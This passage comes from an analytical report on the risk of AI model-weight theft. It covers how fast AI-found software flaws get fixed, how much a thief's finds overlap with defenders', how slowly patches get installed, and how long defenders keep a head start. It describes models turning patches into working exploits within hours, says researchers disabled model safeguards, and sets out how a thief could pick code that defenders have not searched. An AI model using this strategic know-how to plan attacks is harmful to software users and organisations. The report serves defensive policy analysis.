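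Mythos Preview therefore began searching curl late. Its five findings in May yielded only one vulnerability, which was minor. By November, the later batch of 34 reports had yielded six, all of low severity, and nine reports were still undecided. Unless one of those nine proves more serious, the two searches will have found only low-severity flaws. This is the best evidence so far that a stock of serious flaws can run out, at least for the models used so far.

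But the number of flaws rose from one to six because Anthropic sent many more reports. VulnCheck attributes the later batch to OSS Scanner, whose reports go out unchecked. Among the reports Stenberg had ruled on, the share of real vulnerabilities was about the same in both batches.

Both searches are also hard to compare with the 100 bugs that came before them, because most ordinary bugs are not vulnerabilities. Going from 100 bugs to one vulnerability is therefore much weaker evidence than it seems.

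### The Linux kernel

The number of flaws found in the Linux kernel has gone up with each search. WeLiveSecurity, a site run by the security company ESET, describes a 2026 talk at the Black Hat security conference by Yan Shoshitaishvili of Arizona State University. He and a group of undergraduates took as their benchmark a press report that Mythos had found 479 flaws in the kernel. Their own search with older GPT models had found about 300.

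They attribute the difference to the workflow around Mythos. When they built similar workflows around three GPT models, the count rose to about 600. They then trained the models on the properties of known flaws, and the count reached about 1,000.

These were improvements in technique, since the team kept to the same family of models. The result is poor evidence about depletion, because the students were finding flaws faster than they could report them with a proposed fix, so most of the flaws from one search were probably still there during the next. The series does show that the stock was far larger than the first search suggested. If the kernel's developers had fixed all of the first 300 flaws and then stopped, at least 700 of the 1,000 would have remained, assuming all of them are real.

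In this case, better workflows and some extra training more than tripled the number of flaws that older models could find. This complicates the stock model, which treats U as fixed for a given AI model. A thief with an AI model's weights can make both kinds of improvement. A stolen copy may therefore lose value more slowly than defenders repair the flaws it could find on the day of the theft, unless defenders improve their own searches too.

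EconoTimes reports that GPT-6 Cyber reproduced the 1,724 kernel flaws in OpenAI's figure, which means people had already found them. The figure therefore does not extend this series.

### Microsoft

Microsoft's monthly updates cover a wide range of products, and the number of flaws they fix has risen sharply. WeLiveSecurity counts 169 fixed flaws in April 2026, 118 in May, 571 in June and 622 in July. In October, Microsoft fixed 1,407, another record, according to Help Net Security's *November 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026).

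The apparent fivefold jump between May and June is mostly due to a change in what was counted. June's 571 flaws include those in other companies' software, and only 208 were in Microsoft's own. Counting only Microsoft's, June was just slightly above April. July's figure probably also includes other companies' flaws, but October's total is more than twice July's, so the change in counting can't explain the whole increase.

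The most likely cause of the rest is more searching. Microsoft's engineers had received Mythos Preview only in the spring, and a company with so many products needs months to run a new model over all of them. Some of the growth in October may also come from newer models. Of the 1,407 flaws, 78 (under 6%) were critical, so many may be minor problems that nobody would have looked for before.

In the stock model with a constant removal rate, monthly repairs peak in the first month and then fall. Microsoft's repairs were still rising six months after Mythos Preview appeared. This means either that its removal rate was still growing or that new models were adding to the stock as fast as Microsoft reduced it. If the removal rate was growing, the rising number of fixes is good news, because each fix leaves a thief with one fewer flaw to exploit. To tell the explanations apart, we would need to know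 how many of the fixed flaws an earlier search of the same code had missed.

WeLiveSecurity suggests that the discovery of flaws is heading for a peak, because AI can eventually get through all the software written over the past 30 years, which people never could. The article concedes that this may be misplaced optimism. Firefox's fixes may have peaked in April, but Microsoft's had shown no sign of a peak by October.

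### What new code adds

Even if defenders repaired every old flaw, programmers would go on making new ones. In a rough comparison using the OpenBSD data, new code was about as flawed as old code, even though the project is famous for its care. People reported 5.8 flaws per million lines of the baseline version in the four years after its release. The equivalent figure for code that developers added or changed in the next seven versions was 6.2.

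Flaws in new code could have cancelled out much of the progress. The fitted model implies that the baseline had about 129 flaws in its 10.1 million lines, or 12.7 per million. Over the study, developers added or changed another 11.2 million lines. At the same density, these would have contained about 140 new flaws, as many as people reported over the whole period. The estimate is probably too high, because Ozment and Schechter's method counted some old code as new when developers had only renamed a file. But it shows how the number of old flaws could fall while the total hardly changed.

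Later, Shi and colleagues concluded that today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code than earlier ones did, and the study *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* found no evidence that developers were introducing significantly fewer flaws over time.

AI's effect on the volume of code is clearer than its effect on quality. Resilient Cyber quotes an annual audit of commercial programs by the security company Black Duck, in which the average number of open-source vulnerabilities per program doubled in a year to 581. The average number of files per program grew by 74% that year, so vulnerabilities per file rose by only about 15%. Published flaws from all sources also increased by 21% in 2025, which would raise the audit's figure even if the code were no worse. Most of the doubling therefore seems to come from programs getting bigger. The audit does not separate AI-written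 code from the rest, and much of the increase is in open-source components that programmers added.

More code of the same quality is enough to keep the stock of flaws up. In the stock model, the eventual level is b/r, so if AI doubles b, the number of new flaws each month, defenders have to double r, their removal rate, to keep the stock at the same level. The easiest way to keep the stock down is to catch flaws before release. Mozilla plans to have its system scan each change as programmers submit it. Each scan covers a few hundred lines rather than millions, and the person who wrote them is available to fix any mistakes. If most developers did this, b could fall even as the amount of code grew. A later model might still find flaws that the scan missed, as it might in old code.

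### Why the long tail may not drain

Mozilla can run down the stock of flaws in Firefox because it controls every step and pays the people who search for flaws, repair them and release the fixes. It can also remove whole groups of flaws by changing the browser's design, which protects against flaws that nobody has found yet. Several outside researchers had escaped from Firefox's sandbox, the compartment that confines a web page's code, by variations on the same trick. Mozilla changed the design so that the trick no longer worked, rather than repairing each case. When engineers later read the logs of their AI searches, they saw that the models had tried this trick many times and failed.

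Few open-source projects could do the same. In a Tidelift survey quoted by Resilient Cyber, 60% of maintainers were unpaid, and 61% of those worked alone. Of all maintainers surveyed, 60% had quit or considered quitting. The company Sonatype found that the number of actively maintained projects had fallen by 18%. A project without a maintainer has a removal rate of zero, however good the models become, unless someone else takes over the code.

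These projects matter to a thief because larger products depend on them. Black Duck found open-source components in 97% of the commercial programs it audited, with an average of 911 in each. A flaw in a neglected library may therefore give the thief a way into a product whose own developers are careful.

A mixture of fast and slow projects also makes the total misleading. Suppose that 10,000 flaws are divided equally between well-staffed projects, which remove 10% of theirs a month, and neglected ones, which remove 1%. Ignoring new flaws, the stock model gives these made-up figures:

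| Month | Well-staffed projects | Neglected projects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 12 | 1,510 | 4,430 | 5,940 |
| 24 | 450 | 3,930 | 4,390 |

The total number of flaws falls by more than half in two years, while the overall removal rate drops from 5.5% a month to about 2%. Removal slows even though nobody is working any less, because most of the flaws that were easy to get repaired are gone, and 90% of those that remain are in the neglected projects.

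On these numbers, a thief who stole a model in month 24 instead of month 0 would have about 90% fewer flaws left to find in Firefox, but only about 20% fewer in a neglected library. The date of the theft therefore matters most for the software that defenders maintain best.

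## Whether a thief and the defenders find the same flaws

Fixing a flaw hinders a thief only if the thief would otherwise have found it. If defenders fix 5,000 flaws and the thief finds 500 others, the thief can still exploit all 500.

Let o be the overlap, here the share of the thief's flaws that defenders also find, and let f be the share of those common flaws that defenders have fixed by the time the thief strikes. A thief who finds A flaws can then still use:

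A × (1 − o × f)

Finding the same flaws as the thief helps defenders only once they fix them. If defenders find 10% of the thief's flaws and fix them all, the thief can still use the other 90%. The thief can also still use about 90% if defenders find 80% of the flaws but fix only 12% of those they find, which is roughly the share of reported flaws that open-source maintainers had patched by November.

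The overlap percentage also depends on whose total one divides by. If defenders have found 5,000 flaws, including all 500 that the thief found, the overlap is 100% of the thief's total and 10% of the defenders'.

### What people found twice

Two studies in 2017 measured how often people found the same flaws. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, RAND researchers Ablon and Bogart (2017) used information on 207 exploits dating from 2002 to 2016. The exploits came from a private group, some of whose members had worked for governments. The researchers checked whether an outsider had since found and disclosed the flaws behind them. They wanted to compare the group's stock with an adversary's but didn't have one, so they used public discoveries as a stand-in, which they admit is a weak assumption.

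If the group had discarded its dead exploits once a year, it would have lost a median of 5.76% of its stock each time. The median loss over 90 days was 0.87%, and about 40% of the exploits died over the whole 14 years.

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, reported to four software projects. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties reported it.

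| Software | Flaws | Flaws with a second finder | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The OpenSSL figure is probably too low, because the project's records list only one finder even for Heartbleed. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

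The two studies' rates differ partly because they looked at different flaws. The private group selected flaws that made good exploits, and may have used different methods from public bug hunters, who often rely on fuzzing. Herr and colleagues counted a flaw as rediscovered if any two finders found it, even if one was an outsider and the other was Google's own fuzzing system. More people find the easy flaws, and figures from the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd are consistent with this. People rediscovered 16.9% of its most severe flaws but 28.1% of those in the next tier.

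Part of the gap may come from the choice of statistic. Ablon and Bogart also estimated that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average, using a model in which exploits are lost at a constant rate. That implies a loss of 13–14% a year, close to the 12.7% that Herr and colleagues found. The 5.76% is a median of yearly rates that vary widely, and its denominator seems to include exploits whose status was unknown.

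Neither study could count discoveries that people kept secret, so the true overlap was higher. Even so, an attacker in those years could expect most of their stockpiled flaws to stay usable for a long time.

### Estimating how many flaws nobody has found

Overlap also gives an estimate of the total number of flaws, by the method that Geer borrowed from biologists. Suppose that one search finds 400 flaws, another finds 300, and 60 are in both. The second search found 60 of the first one's 400, or 15%. If it also found 15% of all the flaws, the total is:

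400 × 300 / 60 = 2,000

The two searches found 640 distinct flaws between them, which would leave 1,360.

This estimate is too low if both searchers go for the same easy flaws. The made-up numbers below give the same three counts, but the real total is 3,500.

| | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 200 | 3,300 | 3,500 |
| First search finds | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Second search finds | 80 | 220 | 300 |
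| Found by both | 40 | 20 | 60 |

Two-thirds of the flaws that both searches found were easy to find. These easy flaws make it look as if the second search found 15% of all flaws, but it found 40% of the easy ones and about 7% of the hard ones.

The same thing happened in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026). The experiment ran 24 AI models twice each on a program that passes requests to language models and whose flaws were not yet public. GLM-5.3, which did best, found an average of 121 security flaws per run and 160 different flaws across both runs, so the runs had 82 in common. From these figures, the formula gives an estimate of about 180 flaws in the program, but the 24 models together found 265. Defenders who judged their progress by how often one model finds the same flaws again would therefore stop too early.

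### When both sides run the same model

Ablon and Bogart noted that searchers who used the same techniques could find many of the same flaws, even deeply buried ones. A thief who steals the defenders' own model comes close to using the defenders' techniques.

In the experiment with 24 models, two runs of the same model had about 50% to 90% of their confirmed flaws in common, depending on the model. For GLM-5.3, the share was 68%. These figures are several times higher than most of the rates from 2017, but they come from comparing single searches of one small program rather than everything two groups found in a year.

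In *The History Is the Detector*, Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) tested an IBM system that uses rules taken from past patches to pick out suspicious places in a program, then has a model judge each one. They ran it ten times on an old version of Pillow, a Python image library, with OpenAI's small model GPT-5 mini. Each run reported about 134 findings on average. The ten runs together produced 243 different findings, of which 56 appeared in every run and 55 in only one.

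These counts show what would happen if a thief and the defenders both used this system but ran it a different number of times:

| Thief's runs | Defenders' runs | Thief's findings | Missed by defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 134 | 32 (24%) |
| 1 | 9 | 134 | 5 or 6 (4%) |
| 9 | 1 | about 238 | 109 (46%) |

When a thief and the defenders use the same model and tools, the flaws each side finds depend mostly on who searches longer. A run cost about $161, so either side could afford nine runs. The extra findings create a difficulty for defenders, because someone has to check them.

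Nobody confirmed the Pillow findings, and false ones may be more common among those that appeared only once. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) reports a similar pattern. When a model found a flaw that Snyk's own scanner had flagged, it usually found it in all five identical runs (134 of 158 cases, or 85%). Only 22 of the models' 161 other findings (14%) appeared in all five runs, and half appeared just once. If many of those 161 findings were false, two searches would overlap more in the real flaws they found than in everything they reported. But the flaws the scanner flagged may also have been easier to find.

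Defenders who are short of time have a reason to ignore findings that appear only once. *PROBE* (2026), a study of AI bug finding, describes how keeping only repeated findings makes the results more accurate but less complete. Defenders who did this would waste less of the maintainers' time, but they would leave the rarer flaws to a thief willing to test every finding.

### Different models and different tools

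On the Pillow task, GPT-5 mini and three newer OpenAI models largely agreed. One run of GPT-5 mini covered 72–78% of the findings each newer model reported, about the same share as it covered of another GPT-5 mini run. Ten runs combined covered 97–99%. Three models from other companies judged the same places but reported far fewer findings: 36 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 31 for a small Qwen model and 8 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Defenders using any one of these three would have missed at least 70% of what a typical GPT-5 mini run reported, though some of the missed findings may have been false.

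The agreement among the OpenAI models would be good news for defenders whose model was older than the stolen one, because they could compensate by running theirs more often. However, the system had already chosen where the model would look, and a better model's main advantage may be in choosing better places. That version of Pillow contained 21 flaws that later became public, but the system's rules passed only five of them to the model, so repeat runs could not have found the other 16.

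Wu and colleagues also compared five combinations of model and harness on an old version of wolfSSL, an encryption library. They knew of 64 flaws in it from later announcements. IBM's system with GPT-5 mini found 33 of them, OpenAI's security harness 22, Anthropic's 15 and Visa's three. Together, the five combinations found 43, including eight that neither version of IBM's system found.

Anthropic's and Visa's harnesses both used Claude Opus 4.8, but Anthropic's found 15 flaws and Visa's found three. Even if all three were among the 15, defenders using Visa's harness would have found only 20% of the flaws a thief using Anthropic's would have found. The numbers are small, and Visa's harness did poorly overall, but the result shows that defenders using the same model as a thief may still miss many of the flaws the thief finds.

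Defenders can respond by using many models. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's 24-model experiment, only 38 of the 265 flaws (14%) were found by just one model, an average of fewer than two per model. A thief with any one of those models would typically have found very little that defenders using the other 23 had missed. Echo's test showed less overlap, with 100 of its 121 issues found by only one of three models. But Echo ran far fewer searches than Galea Curmi and Wilde, who ran 48 with a common harness that sent every model to the same files.

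*HoF-Bench* (2026) also supports pooling. It gave models below the frontier the files containing real flaws that AI had discovered. Across all their runs, the models found most of these flaws again, but no single run did. Four runs of a model found about 12–20 more flaws than one, and spreading the runs over several models found more still, because each model missed partly different flaws. This suggests that theft adds little for flaws of this kind, since an attacker could find them without the best model. The models did not have to find the right file, though, which is a large part of the work in a big program.

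### Colliding reports

Security researchers now often report flaws that others have already found. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how, in April 2026, Himanshu Anand reported a flaw that let customers of an online store pay nothing. He was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. Someone who handled such reports told him that once one person finds a flaw with an AI tool, many near-identical reports follow within days.

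In another case, Hyunwoo Kim had agreed with the makers of Linux distributions to keep a flaw called Dirty Frag secret for five days while they prepared patches. Within hours, other people who had independently found the same class of flaw published it. Another serious Linux flaw, Copy Fail, had become public a week earlier, which may have prompted several people to look for similar flaws. These cases show that people sometimes find the same flaw independently, but not how often, because nobody hears about the many flaws that have only one finder.

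VulnCheck counted about 1,650 duplicates in Anthropic's ledger in November, compared with 2 in September. These are repeats of Anthropic's own findings, so they can't show how often a thief and the defenders would find the same flaws. They made up 22% of the entries, which suggests at most that Anthropic's searches often return to the same places.

Garrity has better evidence that people outside Anthropic find the same flaws, though much less of it. In September he counted 18 findings that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them. That is under 1% of the 2,736 entries then in the ledger, but about 9% of the 202 marked as fixed. The higher figure is probably fairer, because he counted only findings whose details Anthropic had revealed.

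Even the 9% figure could be too high or too low. It could be too high because maintainers sometimes remove a flaw by accident when they rewrite code, as they did with some of the flaws in the RAND study. It could be too low because Anthropic's researchers check for an existing fix before they report a flaw, so many collisions may be missing from the ledger. Garrity expects collisions to increase as unreported findings get older.

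### How a thief could avoid the overlap

The experiments support Chauvin's view that a shared model favours defenders when both sides search the same code, at least if they also use similar tools, but a thief can choose to search different code.

Attackers already search for flaws in code that nobody has fuzzed. Chauvin considers it overwhelmingly likely that nobody has fuzzed a given part of a finished closed-source program. A thief with a stolen model could similarly use public advisories, which show where defenders have been finding flaws with AI, to choose other places to search.

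As a rough calculation, suppose that defenders find 76% of the flaws a thief finds in code that both sides search, as in single runs on Pillow, and none of those the thief finds elsewhere. If half of the thief's finds are in code that defenders have not searched, the overall overlap falls to 38%. If four-fifths are, it falls to 15%, which is within the range found in the 2017 studies. Defenders would then get almost no advantage from using the same model.

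The thief can also look for different kinds of flaws in the same code. When Galea Curmi and Wilde gave models a map of how a program's functions call one another, the models found fewer passwords and keys left in log files but more flaws that let an outsider make the server send requests to other machines. A thief with the weights could also train the model on the kinds of flaws defenders tend to miss.

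Thieves cannot always choose which code to search, however. A thief who wants to break into as many machines as possible can look for a neglected library that thousands of products use, but one who wants to get into a particular organisation has to search the software it runs. Defenders with the same model have probably found most of the same flaws in current browsers and well-maintained servers, but they may not have looked at an old industrial controller at all.

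## How long fixes take to reach the machines that need them

After defenders write a patch for a flaw that a thief has also found, the thief can still use the flaw against every machine without the patch. Those machines may be in more danger than before, because other attackers can find the flaw by studying the patch.

At least two groups of attackers used flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint before Microsoft released patches in late July 2025, and three more did so afterwards, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Follina, a 2022 flaw in a Windows support tool, also attracted more attackers over time. Chinese-affiliated groups used it before it became public, according to *The Broken Physics of Remediation*, a report from Qualys, which sells tools for managing flaws. Russian military intelligence followed in the first weeks after disclosure,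 and ransomware gangs used it months later against machines that were still unrepaired.

### From patch to exploit in hours

In June 2026, Xiao and colleagues measured how quickly Anthropic's models could turn patches into exploits. They began with 18 patches to Firefox's JavaScript engine. For each one, a model received the code change, the affected component's name, Mozilla's severity rating, and working copies of the engine from before and after the patch. It had no internet access and did not see Mozilla's description of the flaw.

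The model first had to produce an input that crashed the old copy but not the repaired one, which showed that it had found the right mistake. It then had to write an exploit that read a secret from a file JavaScript should not be able to reach. The exploit also had to fail on the repaired copy.

Mythos Preview produced crashes for 14 of the 18 flaws, the first in about 12 minutes and 13 of them within 40 minutes. Opus 4.8 did so for 11 and the older Opus 4.5 for only two. The difference was larger for exploits. Mythos Preview wrote its first working exploit in just under an hour and had eight after about 12 hours. Opus 4.8 wrote two, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 wrote one each, and the other models wrote none.

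These times come from the fastest of three attempts at each step, so an attacker who tried only once would often wait longer or fail. But Mythos Preview was fairly reliable on the easier flaws. In 50 attempts to cause a crash with each of the 18 flaws, it succeeded every time on seven of them.

Windows was harder because Microsoft does not publish its source code, so the models had to work from the finished program. Xiao and colleagues chose 21 flaws in the core of Windows that let an ordinary user take full control of the machine. Mythos Preview produced crashes for 18 of them within six hours and full exploits for eight. The exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. Opus 4.8 produced 15 crashes and came close to an exploit several times, but only Mythos Preview completed any.

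None of these exploits is a complete attack. The Firefox exploits worked on the JavaScript engine alone, without the browser's other protections, and the Windows ones help only someone who can already run programs on the machine. Most patches in each set yielded no exploit. The researchers had switched off the public models' safeguards, which a thief can also do. Stronger models have appeared since June, so a test today would probably give shorter times.

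Even Firefox users, who get fixes quickly, were exposed. Mozilla keeps its source code public, so an attacker can see a fix before the updated browser is available. For the fixes in the study, the median time between those two events was 19 days. Mythos Preview would have had its first exploit 18 days before any user could install the fix.

Mozilla has since moved its small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. If every fix went into the next weekly update, the average wait would still be three or four days, several times the 12 hours Mythos Preview took to write all eight exploits.

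### How quickly organisations install patches

The best recent data on how organisations install fixes cover flaws that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists as known to be used by attackers, which organisations have most reason to repair quickly. The American telecoms company Verizon studied how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with these flaws in 2025. According to CyberScoop, the organisations fully repaired 26% of them, down from 38% the year before, and the median time for a full repair rose from 32 days to 43. The security company Zafran reports that the share left entirely unrepaired rose from 12% to 16%. That would leave 58% repaired on some machines but not others.

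Qualys supplied Verizon with more than a billion records, each covering one flaw on one machine. They show how many of these cases were still open at various times after CISA listed the flaw:

| Days after listing | Still open, 2024 | Still open, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| 28 | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| 91 | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| 182 | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| 364 | 5.1% | 9.0% |

Qualys also gives a median repair time of nine days, compared with Verizon's 43, but the two are measured differently. Qualys counts each machine separately and leaves out those that nobody has repaired, while Verizon counts the time until an organisation has repaired every affected machine. Verizon's figure matters more here because an intruder needs only one unrepaired machine to get in.

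Interpolating between the 2025 figures gives an average exposure of nearly 70 days per machine in the year after CISA listed a flaw. Less than a quarter of that exposure came in the first four weeks, so an attacker who takes a month to write an exploit misses the period when the most machines are exposed, but most of the total exposure is still to come.

Repair also slows over time. Organisations closed 41% of the cases still open on day 28 within the next nine weeks, but only 33% of those still open on day 182 within the next 26 weeks. Between days 280 and 364, the share of cases still open fell only from 9.7% to 9.0%. The stock model uses a constant removal rate, so it underestimates how long the last machines take to fix, even when every flaw already has a patch.

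Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, argues that organisations worked as fast as ever in 2025 but had far more to do, since the number of cases rose by 78% in a year. That figure probably overstates the extra work, because a single Windows update can contain many fixes and close several cases at once. Qualys, where Abbasi works, sells the automated repair that the post recommends.

The evidence for a limit on speed is better. Verizon found that organisations at their best fix only 30–40% of instances of software flaws within a week of detecting them, and that figure has barely changed in years. According to runZero, Verizon suggests this may be the fastest rate possible with current repair practices.

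Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability exploitation now primary origin of data breaches* notes that Verizon gathered its data before the release of Mythos Preview, and so before the present rush of patches. In October 2026, Microsoft fixed about eight times as many flaws as in April. Installing these fixes may take only a little more work if most arrive in the usual monthly updates, but it would take much more if they arrived as separate updates to hundreds of open-source components.

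### Why owners delay

Many organisations invest little in security because nobody has attacked them yet. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* calls them "trailing-edge organizations" and argues that their choice was often reasonable, because skilled attackers were so scarce that most poorly defended companies escaped notice. In a government survey, only 32% of British businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks.

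Other organisations try to patch but miss a vulnerable system. In March 2017 the makers of Apache Struts, an open-source tool for building web applications, announced a serious flaw. The credit-reporting company Equifax received a government warning, began patching at once and finished within days, but it overlooked one old web application. Attackers broke in through that application on 13 May and took records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax did not notice until the end of July.

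Years before the breach, an audit had recommended that Equifax automate patching and keep a complete inventory of its systems. It did neither, and still relied on employees to know which software each application used. Releasing the patch sooner would not have protected the application the company had forgotten. Better models may be able to write patches faster, but an organisation also has to know where to install them.

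The US government has responded by asking federal agencies to patch less overall but fix the worst flaws much faster. Under a CISA directive of June 2026, agencies must consider whether the affected machine is open to the internet, whether attackers can automate the exploit, whether it gives them control, and whether they are already using it. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that agencies must fix a flaw within three days if it meets all four criteria. At one large agency, only 1% of flaws met all four, while 60% could wait until the next system upgrade.

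Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws and now works at runZero, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet a three-day deadline. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to start meeting the new timetable, so it is too early to judge.

Postponing 60% of repairs makes sense if attackers keep ignoring most flaws, as they have so far. Xiao and colleagues' results suggest that predictions about which flaws attackers will ignore are becoming less reliable. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited. Mythos Preview produced crashes for 13 of these 14, and used one rated "unlikely" to take full control of the machine.

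CISA's list has a similar weakness, since a flaw goes on it only after someone has noticed an attack. A thief who attacks quietly could keep a flaw in the slow group for a long time. Whether a machine is open to the internet is a more useful test here, because it doesn't depend on how good the attacker's model is.

### Browsers, servers and devices without updates

Qualys divides machines into groups that receive patches at very different speeds. Laptops, office computers and the programs on them usually update automatically, and the median time to fix a flaw in them is under 14 days. Browsers and current phones can be faster because they download updates by themselves, although a phone stops receiving them when its maker ends support. On these machines, flaws that already have patches are a small part of the danger, and much of the remaining delay comes before the update is released.

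Company servers and network equipment take months to patch. The median repair time was 116 days for a flaw in the backup software Veeam, 125 days for one in Oracle's WebLogic server, and 232 days for one in the software that runs many Cisco routers. These systems often have no automatic updates, and installing a patch may interrupt a service that the whole company uses. Owners therefore test the patch first and wait for an agreed maintenance period to install it.

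Attackers first used the WebLogic flaw 71 days after it became public, but the average organisation took 242 days to repair it. Criminals used the flaw to install software that mined cryptocurrency on other people's servers.

A late patch may also fail to remove an intruder who has already broken in. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes spies who hide software on routers and other network devices, which often cannot run ordinary security tools. The software routinely survives restarts and standard repairs, and some of these spies went unnoticed for nearly 400 days. CISA (2026) now requires agencies in certain cases to check whether anyone broke in before the patch was installed.

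Industrial controllers, medical devices and small internet-connected gadgets are the slowest to receive fixes, and there are few good figures for them. Some cannot be updated at all, and others have to wait for a maintenance window or depend on a manufacturer that controls the software. Chauvin adds that many systems still run some projects their developers have abandoned.

If a device gets no updates, finding and patching a flaw it shares with other products can make it less safe, because attackers can learn about the flaw once it is published and the device's owner can't fix it. The owner can still block traffic to the device or separate it from the rest of the network, which also protects against flaws that nobody has found yet.

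### EternalBlue and WannaCry

EternalBlue, an exploit for Microsoft Windows, is the clearest precedent for the use of stolen attack tools against unpatched machines. The US National Security Agency (NSA) knew about the exploit for years and may have used it. After hackers obtained it, the agency warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. The hackers published the exploit in April. In May, attackers used it in WannaCry, a program that encrypted a computer's files, demanded a ransom and spread to other machines by itself.

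WannaCry reached hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses, according to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*. Investigators attributed it to North Korea, which did not need to steal the exploit from the NSA because it was already public. Victims paid only about $250,000 in ransom. The damage would have been greater if Marcus Hutchins, an outside security researcher, had not slowed the attack.

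Microsoft limited the damage by releasing a patch before the hackers published EternalBlue. Owners had about a month to install it before publication, and 59 days before WannaCry. If the hackers had published EternalBlue before the NSA warned Microsoft, even careful users of the affected versions of Windows would have been exposed.

At the repair rates Qualys recorded in 2025, about 27% of affected machines would still be vulnerable 59 days after CISA listed a flaw. An attacker with an exploit ready within a day of the patch would find nearly all affected machines vulnerable, three to four times as many. This comparison is rough because Qualys counts from the listing, which often comes after the patch. But it suggests that an attack like WannaCry could do more harm today even if owners were no slower to fix their machines than before.

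The date of a model theft matters in a similar way, but EternalBlue stopped working on a machine once its owner installed Microsoft's March update. A stolen model can turn each new batch of patches into exploits, so the owner would have to install each month's patches before the thief could exploit the flaws they fix.

The NSA could also tell Microsoft exactly what to repair. An AI company whose model weights were stolen could report every flaw its own searches had found, which might include most of what the thief would find in the same code. But it couldn't list the flaws the thief would find in code the company had never searched.

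Secrecy could make a stolen model more or less dangerous than EternalBlue. A thief who kept the weights private would be only one attacker, whereas anyone could use EternalBlue. But EternalBlue's publication also gave owners a clear reason to install the March update, and a thief who stayed secret would give them no such warning.

### How much of the window is unknown flaws

Attackers already use many flaws before a patch exists. Mandiant's figures, as reported by Help Net Security, put the average time from patch to first attack at 63 days in 2018, minus one day in 2024 and minus seven days in 2025, where a negative number means the attack came before the patch. A few very early attacks can make the average negative even if most attacks come after the patch. For example, if attackers first use ten flaws three days after the patch and one flaw 110 days before it, the average is about minus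 seven days.

Qualys instead counted individual flaws. Of 52 prominent flaws with a known date of first attack, attackers used 26 before the flaws became public, three on the same day and 23 later. Prominent flaws may not be typical.

Unrepaired machines account for more of the exposure when it includes how long each machine stays vulnerable. Qualys estimates that Follina exposed the average affected organisation for about 33,000 machine-days (the number of vulnerable machines multiplied by the days each stayed vulnerable). About 36% of this came in the month before disclosure, when attackers were using the flaw but defenders did not know about it. The rest came afterwards, mostly after the organisation had repaired more than half of its machines.

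The balance would be different just after models crossed the discovery threshold, because defenders would only have begun to patch the flaws within reach. Suppose that there are 10,000 such flaws, that software makers patch 10% of the remainder each month, and that programmers add no new ones. Suppose also that owners install the patches at Qualys' 2025 rates and never repair the last 9% of cases. Averaged over all affected machines, these made-up numbers give:

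| Month | Open flaws without a patch | Open flaws with a patch | Share with a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,000 | 530 | 6% |
| 6 | 5,310 | 1,130 | 18% |
| 12 | 2,820 | 1,110 | 28% |
| 24 | 800 | 960 | 55% |

In the first months, nearly all open flaws have no patch. Defenders know about some of them, including most of the flaws Anthropic has reported to open-source maintainers. After two years, slightly more than half of the open flaws have patches that owners have not installed. That share would probably be higher in practice, because most flaws never reach CISA's list and owners fix those less urgently.

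The number of flaws with uninstalled patches hardly changes after month 6. A thief who stole the model in month 24 instead of month 1 would have 91% fewer unpatched flaws to exploit, but almost twice as many that already had a patch. The date of the theft therefore matters mainly for unpatched flaws. For flaws with a patch, how promptly owners install updates matters more, and an attacker may not need the stolen model if another model can work from the patch.

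On a device that never receives updates, all 10,000 flaws would still be open after two years, and patches for other machines would have revealed about 9,200 of them.

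## How long defenders keep their head start

Defenders who get a model first can repair flaws before attackers can look for them. A theft ends this head start early, at least over the thief. It would end soon anyway, because rival companies catch up and someone eventually publishes the weights of a comparable model. The sooner it would have ended without the theft, the less the thief gains.

### The adaptation buffer

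The AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the defenders' head start an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She means the limited time when people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI but attackers cannot yet do it.

The buffer is temporary because the cost of reproducing any given level of ability falls quickly, even though training the best model of the day gets more expensive every year. Toner writes that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. A government that wants to keep criminals from gaining a fixed ability, such as breaking into the power grid, would have to watch more and more people with smaller and smaller computers. Toner therefore thinks that blocking access indefinitely would be ineffective and oppressive, and that society should use the delay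 to prepare.

Running costs have fallen in the same way, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On cyber tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost 28 cents.

Toner writes that developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the date when an ability becomes widely available, and forecasters can lengthen it by predicting the ability earlier so that preparation starts sooner. A theft ends the buffer early for one attacker. If a comparable model becomes freely available L months after the first one appears, and a thief copies the first one in month s, the thief has the ability L − s months before other attackers. With L = 6, a theft in month 1 gives the thief a five-month lead, and a theft in month 5 gives a one-month lead. If the thief publishes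 the weights, other attackers get the model too, and the buffer ends.

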